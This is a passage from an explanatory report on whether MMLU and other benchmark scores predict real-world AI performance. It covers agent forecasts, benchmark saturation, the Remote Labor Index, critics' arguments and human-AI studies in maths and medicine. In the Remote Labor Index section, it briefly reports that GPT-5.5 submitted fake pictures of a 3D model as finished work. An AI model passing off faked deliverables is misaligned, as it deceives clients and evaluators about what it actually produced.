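Those predictions were for new questions from familiar benchmarks. For a harder test, Arda and colleagues estimated the skills again using only MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. For each question in MuSR and IFEval, they then picked the model, out of 3,811, with the highest predicted chance of answering correctly, and checked whether it had.

| How the model was picked | Right on MuSR (%) | Right on IFEval (%) |
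|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.5 | 43.7 |
| Always the strongest single model | 46.7 | 73.1 |
| By skills estimated from the three other benchmarks | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| By skills estimated from all five (fewer test questions) | 54.4 | 82.0 |

Arda and colleagues conclude that transfer worked for multi-step reasoning but failed for following instructions. On MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning, though, choosing models by skill only matched always using the strongest model. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it did no better than choosing at random. A typical IFEval task is to write a social media post entirely in lower case that uses a certain word at least twice, and competition mathematics doesn't exercise those skills. But missing skills can't be the whole explanation, since the other three benchmarks covered all the skills involved in 77% of IFEval's questions.

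The table also contains a result that favours transfer. The strongest single model, chosen for its overall accuracy on training questions that came mostly from BIG-Bench Hard, scored 73.1% on IFEval, compared with 43.7% for a randomly picked model. So the detailed profile of 100 skills failed, but the cruder assumption that a model good at puzzles will also be good at following instructions held up. A single model is weak evidence for that assumption.

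A model can get better at following instructions without changing much in other skills. Arda and colleagues compared 81 base models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, estimated mastery of the instruction-following skills tested by IFEval was 0.126 higher on average in the trained versions. For mathematics and graduate-level science, the difference was close to zero or slightly negative in most model families. If this training affects MMLU scores as it affected the science results, those scores would not reflect most of what the training adds.

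### Predicting agents from simple benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used ordinary benchmarks to predict how well models work as agents (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024). They reduced scores on seven tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, to three principal components. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve relating these components to results on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds.

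"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" used seven benchmark scores, including MMLU, to predict how well models perform on agent tasks. To imitate a forecast of future models, the study fitted its curves without the top 10% of models on each agent benchmark, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The curves predicted these models' results accurately, even though the models used for the fit had done much worse. But these are only three predictions about two models, and almost any curve that rises steadily with general ability might have predicted them accurately too. HumanEval, a programming test, had a large weight in both forecasts. MMLU mattered for AgentBench, while the arithmetic problems of GSM8K mattered more for AgentBoard. These weights are hard to estimate precisely because the seven scores correlate so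 closely.

A larger test in the same paper bears on whether pretraining computation explains why scores rise together. For two tasks, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves on 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B. They then used the curves to predict how 30 models trained with more would perform. Forecasts from benchmark scores had much smaller errors than forecasts from the amount of computation. Within a family of models, such as the Llama 2 series, the first component rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of computation. But some families get more ability out of the same computation than others, and benchmark scores reflect that difference. The researchers published their curves in May 2024, and the forecasts held up for models released later, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

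The models in that study are now old, but *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) makes similar forecasts for 14 more recent ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The goal was a cheap substitute for agent benchmarks. By the paper's figures, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while 100 short questions cost roughly a dollar.

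For each agent benchmark, Song and colleagues searched 19 ordinary benchmarks for questions on which success correlated with success on the agent benchmark. They selected 100 of these questions and fitted a weighted sum of the results to predict the agent score. They repeated the whole procedure 14 times, each time leaving out one model and predicting its score.

| Agent benchmark | Task | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order (%) | Most questions that can be from MMLU (of 100) |
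|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answering questions with a browser and other tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs whose reports include images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85 | 2 |
| SWT-bench | Writing tests that expose a bug | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90 | 0 |

These are good forecasts for so few questions, but at most 12 of the 400 chosen questions can have come from MMLU, based on Song and colleagues' counts of how many exercise each ability. MMLU was by far the largest source available, with 28,084 of the roughly 60,000 questions that the paper lists. The 100 questions chosen for SWT-bench all came from a planning test called PlanBench and three benchmarks with images.

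Knowledge may still be useful to an agent despite this result. The method relies on questions on which the 14 models differ, and models this strong get most MMLU questions right. Song and colleagues give the same reason for the small share of programming questions in their selection for SWE-bench Verified, which tests only programming. MMLU could have predicted agents' results in 2024 and still contribute almost nothing in 2026 simply because it has become too easy.

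With tens of thousands of candidate questions and only 14 models, many questions will match the agents' results by coincidence, and some of the selected questions may also be among them. This could be why visual puzzles help to predict SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks contain no images. Leaving out one model at a time reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because several models in the set are closely related to another. When the method predicts Claude Opus 4.6, for example, its data still include Claude Opus 4.5.

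### Why prediction gets harder among the leaders

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest average error in the table and the worst ranking. Both would follow if the 14 models scored close together on it. A forecast near the average would then never be far off, but even a small error could put two models in the wrong order.

Statisticians call the general problem range restriction. Height is a fairly good guide to who would win a basketball game between two randomly chosen adults. Among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it says much less, although height is as useful on the court as ever. If two tests correlate at *r* across all models, and we then look only at a group whose scores on the first test have a fraction *u* of the original spread, the correlation within the group is

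$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

When both scores are expressed in standard deviations, the score on the second test is *r* times the score on the first, plus scatter with a variance of 1 − *r*². Narrowing the group reduces the standard deviation of the predictable part from *r* to *ru* but leaves the scatter unchanged, so scatter makes up more of the remaining differences. With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.2, the formula gives a correlation of 0.18/√0.2224, or about 0.38.

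| Spread on the first test, compared with all models (%) | Correlation with the second test | Pairs of models in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 86 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 76 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 62 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 56 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and guessing would give 50%. A score can therefore predict very well across generations of models but be only a little better than guessing for choosing among the current leaders. This can happen even if the test and the abilities stay the same.

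MMLU is now in roughly this position. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* that frontier models score above 88%. Errors in the answer key would limit even a perfect model to about 97%, so the leaders fall within a nine-point band. That band is about a sixth of the 53 points between GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 and the ceiling. The real correlation among leaders may be even lower than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the scatter stays the same. Near the ceiling, faulty questions, prompts and memorized answers account for a larger share of the differences between models.

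### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how many benchmarks have stopped separating the best models. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance alone could produce:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference. The index *S* is 1 if the two models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high saturation. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

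The count of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace the number of questions with its square root when calculating the standard error. Otherwise, a benchmark with many questions would have a tiny standard error and almost never count as saturated. For example, if the first and fifth models scored 92% and 90% on MMLU, the square root would give a standard error of 3.7 points and an index of 0.75, so MMLU would be highly saturated. Using all 14,042 questions would give a standard error of 0.34 points and an index of practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. The study's ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

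Saturation was most consistently related to a benchmark's age and size. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend alone could be chance. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added. Benchmarks built by experts also seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

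Keeping test questions secret and asking for free answers are popular remedies for saturation, but neither made a visible difference in the study. Only four of its benchmarks had secret questions, while 31 asked for free answers and 28 had fixed options. So removing MMLU's options probably wouldn't keep it useful for comparing the best models for much longer, though it might make it a better measure of knowledge. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news, because on a valid test it may mean that models have mastered the task.

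### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is one of the most direct tests of whether AI can do work that people pay for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 on the July 2026 results, describes the test as 240 real freelance projects from the platform Upwork, worth more than $144,000 in total. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

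The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare this with what a professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit. There are no answer options, so random guessing scores zero.

| Results from | System | Projects passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
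| October 2025 | Manus (the best agent at launch) | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | about 21 |

The November figures are from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

The rise comes partly from better models and partly from changes to the test setup. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for corrections. Claude Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while the other models could spend up to $50. US export controls interrupted the test after Claude Fable 5 had completed only 218 of the projects, but 新智元 reports that it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

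The Center also tried replacing the human judges with AI judges calibrated on older models. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

### Exam scores beside paid work

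The index shows that an MMLU score predicts little about the level of performance on such projects. Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% on MMLU in December 2023. By 2025, gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, had the same score, and that October the best agent passed six of the 240 projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 passed about 99. The best MMLU score could rise by only a few points over those months because it was already close to the maximum.

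The trends differ just as much. The best reported MMLU score roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023, while the success rate on projects like these presumably stayed close to zero, given how low it still was in 2025. MMLU scores then leveled off, and success on paid work began to rise quickly. Someone using MMLU to forecast performance on paid work would have expected rapid improvement too early and then none when it began.

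Performance on exams and paid work could still depend on a single ability. In the item response formula, scores on an easy test and a hard test can depend on the same *θ* but rise fastest at different levels of it. Suppose that the projects and an exam without faulty questions discriminate equally well, with *a* = 1. Raising the pass rate on the projects from 2.5% to 41.3% then takes an increase in *θ* of about 3.3, which would also lift an exam score from 90% to 99.6%. On MMLU, errors in the answer key would hide most of that gain. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the failure of high exam scores to predict performance on paid work doesn't prove that the two draw on unrelated abilities.

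MMLU scores also don't help much in ranking the leading models. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 passed about twice as many projects as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, a 20-point gap far too large to be chance. Models that all score above 88% on MMLU can differ by at most nine points, and differences in prompts and scoring have moved published scores by as much as five. But the July results on the index for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 correspond to 20 and 15 projects, a difference too small to rank those two reliably.

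Broader and harder benchmarks separate the top models better, but a high rank on them doesn't guarantee a given standard of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its own combined benchmark index.

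## The critics' case that benchmark scores do not carry over to real use

Critics of benchmarks had long expected gaps like the one between models' high exam scores and their poor results on paid freelance projects. Some reject in principle any inference from a test score to general ability. Others accept that scores carry some information but say nobody has shown that it applies to real use. Studies of people working with language models, including one built from MMLU questions, allow readers to check parts of the critics' case.

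### The museum of everything

In a 1974 Sesame Street book, the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms follow no system (one is called "The Carrot Room"), and the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that benchmarks of general ability fail for much the same reasons as the museum. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

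1. A general ability, such as understanding language, applies to an open-ended range of tasks and settings.
2. A benchmark is a finite dataset that reflects the place, language and outlook of the people who made it.
3. Its makers chose the tasks mostly for convenience, without a theory of which tasks would represent the ability.
4. Therefore no such benchmark can measure general ability. Adding more tasks doesn't help, just as more rooms wouldn't complete the museum.

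Raji and colleagues use ImageNet and GLUE as their cases. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and chose among them mainly on practical criteria such as licensing and file formats. In ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Although MMLU isn't one of their cases, the third premise fits it well, because the students who collected its questions took what was free online.

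A test's finite size does not by itself support the conclusion. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions because the pollster knows who the voters are and picks among them at random. Nobody has a comparable list of the tasks that general ability covers, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise. Even that premise weakens rankings less than absolute scores. Scores on very different benchmarks rise together, so a haphazard collection of tasks can still put most models in roughly the right order. Most of the evidence for this appeared after 2021.

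However, a ranking doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular use. Raji and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who notes that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. MMLU's average combines 57 subjects in which the accuracy needed varies as widely.

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, add that a score is evidence of an ability only if the task requires that ability. A diligent scholar and an answer key would both get 100% on an exam, but only the scholar understands the subject. New questions would quickly reveal the difference. Saxon and colleagues accept that benchmark scores often predict scores on similar tests, but they doubt that the scores predict how a model will behave in a particular job.

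Saxon and colleagues give the example of an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount against company policy. A Canadian court then made the airline pay the discount. The researchers presume that the chatbot ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, and doubt that any general benchmark would have predicted the mistake. The airline could have found the problem by testing the chatbot against company policy, for instance with a second model playing difficult customers. Saxon and colleagues therefore want companies to ignore general benchmarks when deciding whether to deploy a model.

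### Fodor's argument

Fodor's critique of February 2025 is about evidence more than principle:

1. A benchmark score is meaningful only if it is a good guide to performance on related real-world tasks.
2. Developers design and tune models to score well on benchmarks, which makes the scores less informative.
3. Few benchmark creators have shown that high scores go with good performance on tasks that matter outside the test.
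4. Models often fail when someone changes an irrelevant detail of a question, so they must have relied on surface patterns instead of the structure of the problem.
5. Therefore benchmark scores are not a reliable indicator of general cognitive ability.

The second premise is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Fodor compares it to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes those scores worse predictors of performance on other tasks. In one study Fodor cites, training models on the practice portions of several benchmarks doubled their scores, and training on some benchmarks lowered scores on others. The equal-practice experiments also support this premise, although they suggest tuning for tests hides a common factor more than it creates one.

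The best evidence for the third premise came later that year, in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The paper started from 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and the experts recorded how each one supported its claims.

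| What the article does | Share of articles (%) |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2 |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4 |
| Compares the benchmark with others of a similar kind | 35.2 |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Uses statistical tests or margins of error to compare results | 16.0 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10 |

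About 39% of the articles relied at least partly on data that were easy to get, which can subtly distort a test. For example, examiners writing a mathematics exam that bans calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The percentages in the table are approximate because agreement between two reviewers of the same article averaged only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

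The review shows that most benchmark creators have not tested whether scores are linked to performance on real tasks, which leaves open whether the link exists. Other researchers have since supplied some of the missing evidence for MMLU. For example, forecasts from 2024 used it and six other benchmarks to predict how well models work as agents.

### Whether models still fail on altered questions

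Fodor's fourth premise rests on many experiments. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, changed the names and numbers in arithmetic word problems, which lowered models' accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points. Adding a detail that seemed important but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65 points, and by 17 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In another experiment, GPT-4's accuracy on a logic problem fell from over 95% to about 40% when the researchers added irrelevant rules and changed the order of the premises.

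An older experiment shows how a model can do well on a test without learning the task. Researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on logic puzzles that a program generated. It solved nearly all new puzzles from the same program. When a different program generated puzzles using the same rules of logic, BERT's accuracy on the harder ones fell close to chance. It had learned statistical quirks of the first program that were too subtle for a person to notice.

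All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and o1-preview's smaller loss suggests that reasoning models are less easily distracted. But *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested models on medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) and found that even strong models still change their advice when the patient's text varies in ways that don't matter clinically.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which family or friends played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the recommendation much more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7), mostly towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, and the true ratio could be from about 4 to 37, but even the low end is a large effect.

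The effect appeared in borderline cases, which is consistent with what happens when researchers reorder the options of a multiple-choice question: the answers that change are mostly ones that were already uncertain. So current models may be fairly stable on questions that are easy for them and still be easy to sway on close calls. This claim is weaker than Fodor's because it doesn't imply that the models' correct answers are generally shallow. It still matters, because real decisions include many more close calls than exams with one clearly right answer per question.

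### Intelligence tests and everyday tasks

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of abstract puzzles often treated as intelligence tests, with their standing on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two replies. They also looked at three practical benchmarks, which covered science questions, extracting names and other items from text, and programming questions. Models that did better on the puzzles were often no better elsewhere, and the researchers conclude that such tests don't predict usefulness.

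This is weak evidence about MMLU. The comparison uses charts that show models' scores side by side, so it is hard to judge how weakly the scores are related. ARC-AGI puzzles also require very little knowledge, unlike MMLU, and user votes partly reflect a reply's style.

Dhar and colleagues' alternative is more useful here. They propose dropping the idea of intelligence and measuring *generality*, which they define as a model's average success across tasks:

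$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here *f<sub>M</sub>(t)* is how well model *M* does on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* gives the probability of meeting each task. The definition doesn't assume a hidden trait or a fixed list of important tasks. But calculating the average requires choosing *Q*, and Raji and colleagues' objection applies to that choice. An MMLU score is an average of this kind if *Q* covers only practice exam questions. A hospital or a law firm would need a sample of its own tasks.

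They also point out that two models with the same average can differ greatly, because one fails at easy tasks and the other only at the hardest. GPT-3 had the first problem when it did better on college mathematics than on elementary mathematics. To capture this, they let *ψ(h)* be a model's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, and measure how widely its successes are spread around their average difficulty *h̄*:

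$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2 \, \psi(h)\, dh$$

A model with a smaller *S* counts as more general, but this comparison works only between models with the same overall success. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond has an *S*² of 1/12. One that solves every task up to difficulty 2 has an *S*² of 8/12, so it would count as less general even though it can do everything the first model can and more.

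### What benchmark users say

Fodor also cites *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews held in September 2024 with 19 people in the United States who use benchmarks at work. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A low score could end a project, but a model needed more than a high score to be released.

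The groups differed in what they thought an improvement meant. For researchers, beating the previous best score was often enough, and one said a paper that didn't would not get published. People in product and policy work wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and they mostly built their own tests or tried the model by hand. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. Those who worked on speech recognition were happier with their benchmarks, because the share of words a system gets wrong is very close to what its users care about.

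In interviews with nineteen people about benchmarks, a software developer dismissed MMLU as full of "totally irrelevant stuff" and wrong answers. Fodor quotes this remark and describes most of the interviewees as sceptical that benchmarks are relevant to real tasks. That fairly describes the interviewees in product and policy, but Fodor leaves out that those in research generally found benchmarks suitable for tracking progress. The sample was small and many were recruited through contacts and social media, so we can't tell from it how common these opinions are, and opinions can't establish whether a score predicts anything. Still, many of the interviewees who choose models for a living don't treat a high score as sufficient.

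### MMLU questions as conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested whether MMLU scores carry over to people using a model. They chose 396 questions on elementary, high school and college mathematics, conceptual physics and moral scenarios, after removing faulty ones. Online workers received a question with its four options and had to discuss it with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B before answering. The workers worded their messages freely and earned ten cents for each right answer. The main study had 650 participants.

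The models also answered every question 50 times alone. When they had to reply with a single letter, as in the usual MMLU test, their accuracy in each subject differed by an average of 21 points from that of people using the same model. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could reply freely, so roughly half of the gap came from the answer format.

The advantage of the better model also shrank when people used it. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when both worked alone with free-form replies, by 9 when people consulted the model straight away, and by 5 when they had first tried the question themselves. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), which studied assistants that look up documents before answering, a model with 8 billion parameters was as accurate as one with 70 billion once people worked with the assistants. These studies suggest that a large lead on a benchmark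 can make little difference to users, but they cover too few models to show whether a whole ranking would stay the same.

Only 34% of the conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the person passing on the question almost word for word, the model answering it, and the person submitting that answer. To find out what went wrong in the others, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model always got right alone but that a person using it got wrong:

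| What the model told the person | GPT-4o (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36 | 23 |
| A wrong answer | 21 | 43 |
| No clear answer | 43 | 34 |

In most of these conversations, then, the model never gave the answer it was able to give. People often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem needed. (GPT-4o sorted the conversations into these groups, so the percentages may contain some errors.)

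Conversation also helped. After using a model, people corrected 54% of the answers they had got wrong on their own and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. They also correctly answered some questions that the model almost always failed alone, and in nearly half of those cases the model had produced the right answer in response to their prompts.

### Patients and chatbots

People did not benefit in the same way in a medical trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and circumstances. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three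 groups used a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case (%) | Mentioned one when talking to a participant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

Fewer than 34.5% of responses in each group that had a model named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants chose the right next step about 43% of the time, with or without a model. Of the three models, Command R+ performed worst when tested alone but was the most likely to mention a relevant condition in conversation, although chance could explain that reversal.

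Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions. These came from MedQA, a benchmark much like MMLU's professional medicine section. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored over 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Across the ten cases, the exam results were largely unrelated to how well people did. But a modest relation would have been hard to detect, because some cases had very few matching exam questions (only six for tinnitus).

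Replacing the participants with a model didn't solve the problem either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different cases.

### Missing ability or bad communication

The trial's figures show roughly where the loss occurred. Given the full case, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average. In conversation they mentioned one about 69% of the time, so some 26 points were lost before the model had made a useful suggestion. At least another 34 were lost between the model's suggestions and the participant's final answer. The models plainly had the medical knowledge, which supports the measurement assumption, so the failure was in transfer to real use.

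Users are only partly to blame for this. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Doctors have the same problem with patients, and they solve it by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a model's performance alone and its performance with patients who must describe their own problem.

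Recent models are still poor at asking for missing information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on conversations in which a patient reveals symptoms gradually. When the right step was to ask for more information, models with a short prompt for the task did so only 33.5% of the time. On *PSEBench* (2026), a test of sorting reports about patient safety incidents, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually reached the right verdict but behaved inconsistently when they had to gather information. Knowing what to ask is a separate ability that MMLU can't measure, because an exam question is supposed to contain everything the test-taker needs.

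The models' suggestions were also hard to use. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Participants chose among the suggestions barely better than at random, since 38.7% of the conditions they listed were right. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

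The user's skill makes a large difference to the results. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 medical students in which those with a language model made the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which symptoms to mention and could judge the replies. But medical training doesn't guarantee a benefit. In a small pilot trial, *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, students with a model handled simulated emergencies no faster or more accurately than those without one. The researchers suspect that the students with a model wrote poor prompts and relied on it too much.

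Evidence from other fields suggests that the gap could widen as models improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older AI systems. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The pair outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger partner, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. So the more a model outperforms its users, the more its score may overstate what they will achieve with it.

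An exam-style test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of an earlier triage test with and without its exam-like instructions, and attributed some of the measured failures to those instructions. Poor communication can't account for every failure, since agents on the Remote Labor Index receive the client's full brief and files, and even the best agent fails most of the projects.

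### The mathematical results

Fodor applied the same doubts to FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and very difficult mathematics problems kept private to prevent contamination. The answers are numerical, so the test doesn't check the reasoning, and Fodor thought a model might reach them through "complex but superficial heuristics". OpenAI had also helped fund the benchmark and had at least some of the solutions.

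Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, yet he had predicted only 32% by the end of the year. But Fodor asked what such a score would mean, and a high score alone doesn't answer that question.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much better answer. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude to prove this conjecture about prime numbers, open since 1859. Claude had no existing solution to memorize. A lucky guess at the end would not have been enough either, because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the success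 belongs to an expert and a model together. The medical trial was nearly the opposite, because its users didn't know what to tell the model or which of its suggestions to trust.

Fodor argued that reasoning models imitate steps from their training data instead of learning the structure of a problem, so they should not reliably solve problems that are truly new. Whether or not that describes how the models work, it is no longer a good reason to expect them to fail at mathematics. At least in this case, high FrontierMath scores did reflect real mathematical ability.

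None of this shows that MMLU is a good predictor. Its top scores had already levelled off when models moved from school competition problems to famous open problems, so MMLU alone would have shown almost none of that progress. Fodor's complaint that few benchmark creators test whether scores are linked to performance on real tasks also still holds, because success in one subject can't show that other benchmarks are good predictors.

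Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that work, and users can discard the failures. Nobody can check advice to a worried patient in this way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

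If the critics are right, success in mathematics is fairly weak evidence of ability in open-ended work, and MMLU has the same limitation because every question has an answer key. Its scores should then predict performance on other tasks with checkable answers better than they predict how well a model advises a patient or satisfies a client. Performance on open-ended work can still improve quickly while the gap between the two kinds of task grows, as recent progress on the Remote Labor Index suggests.
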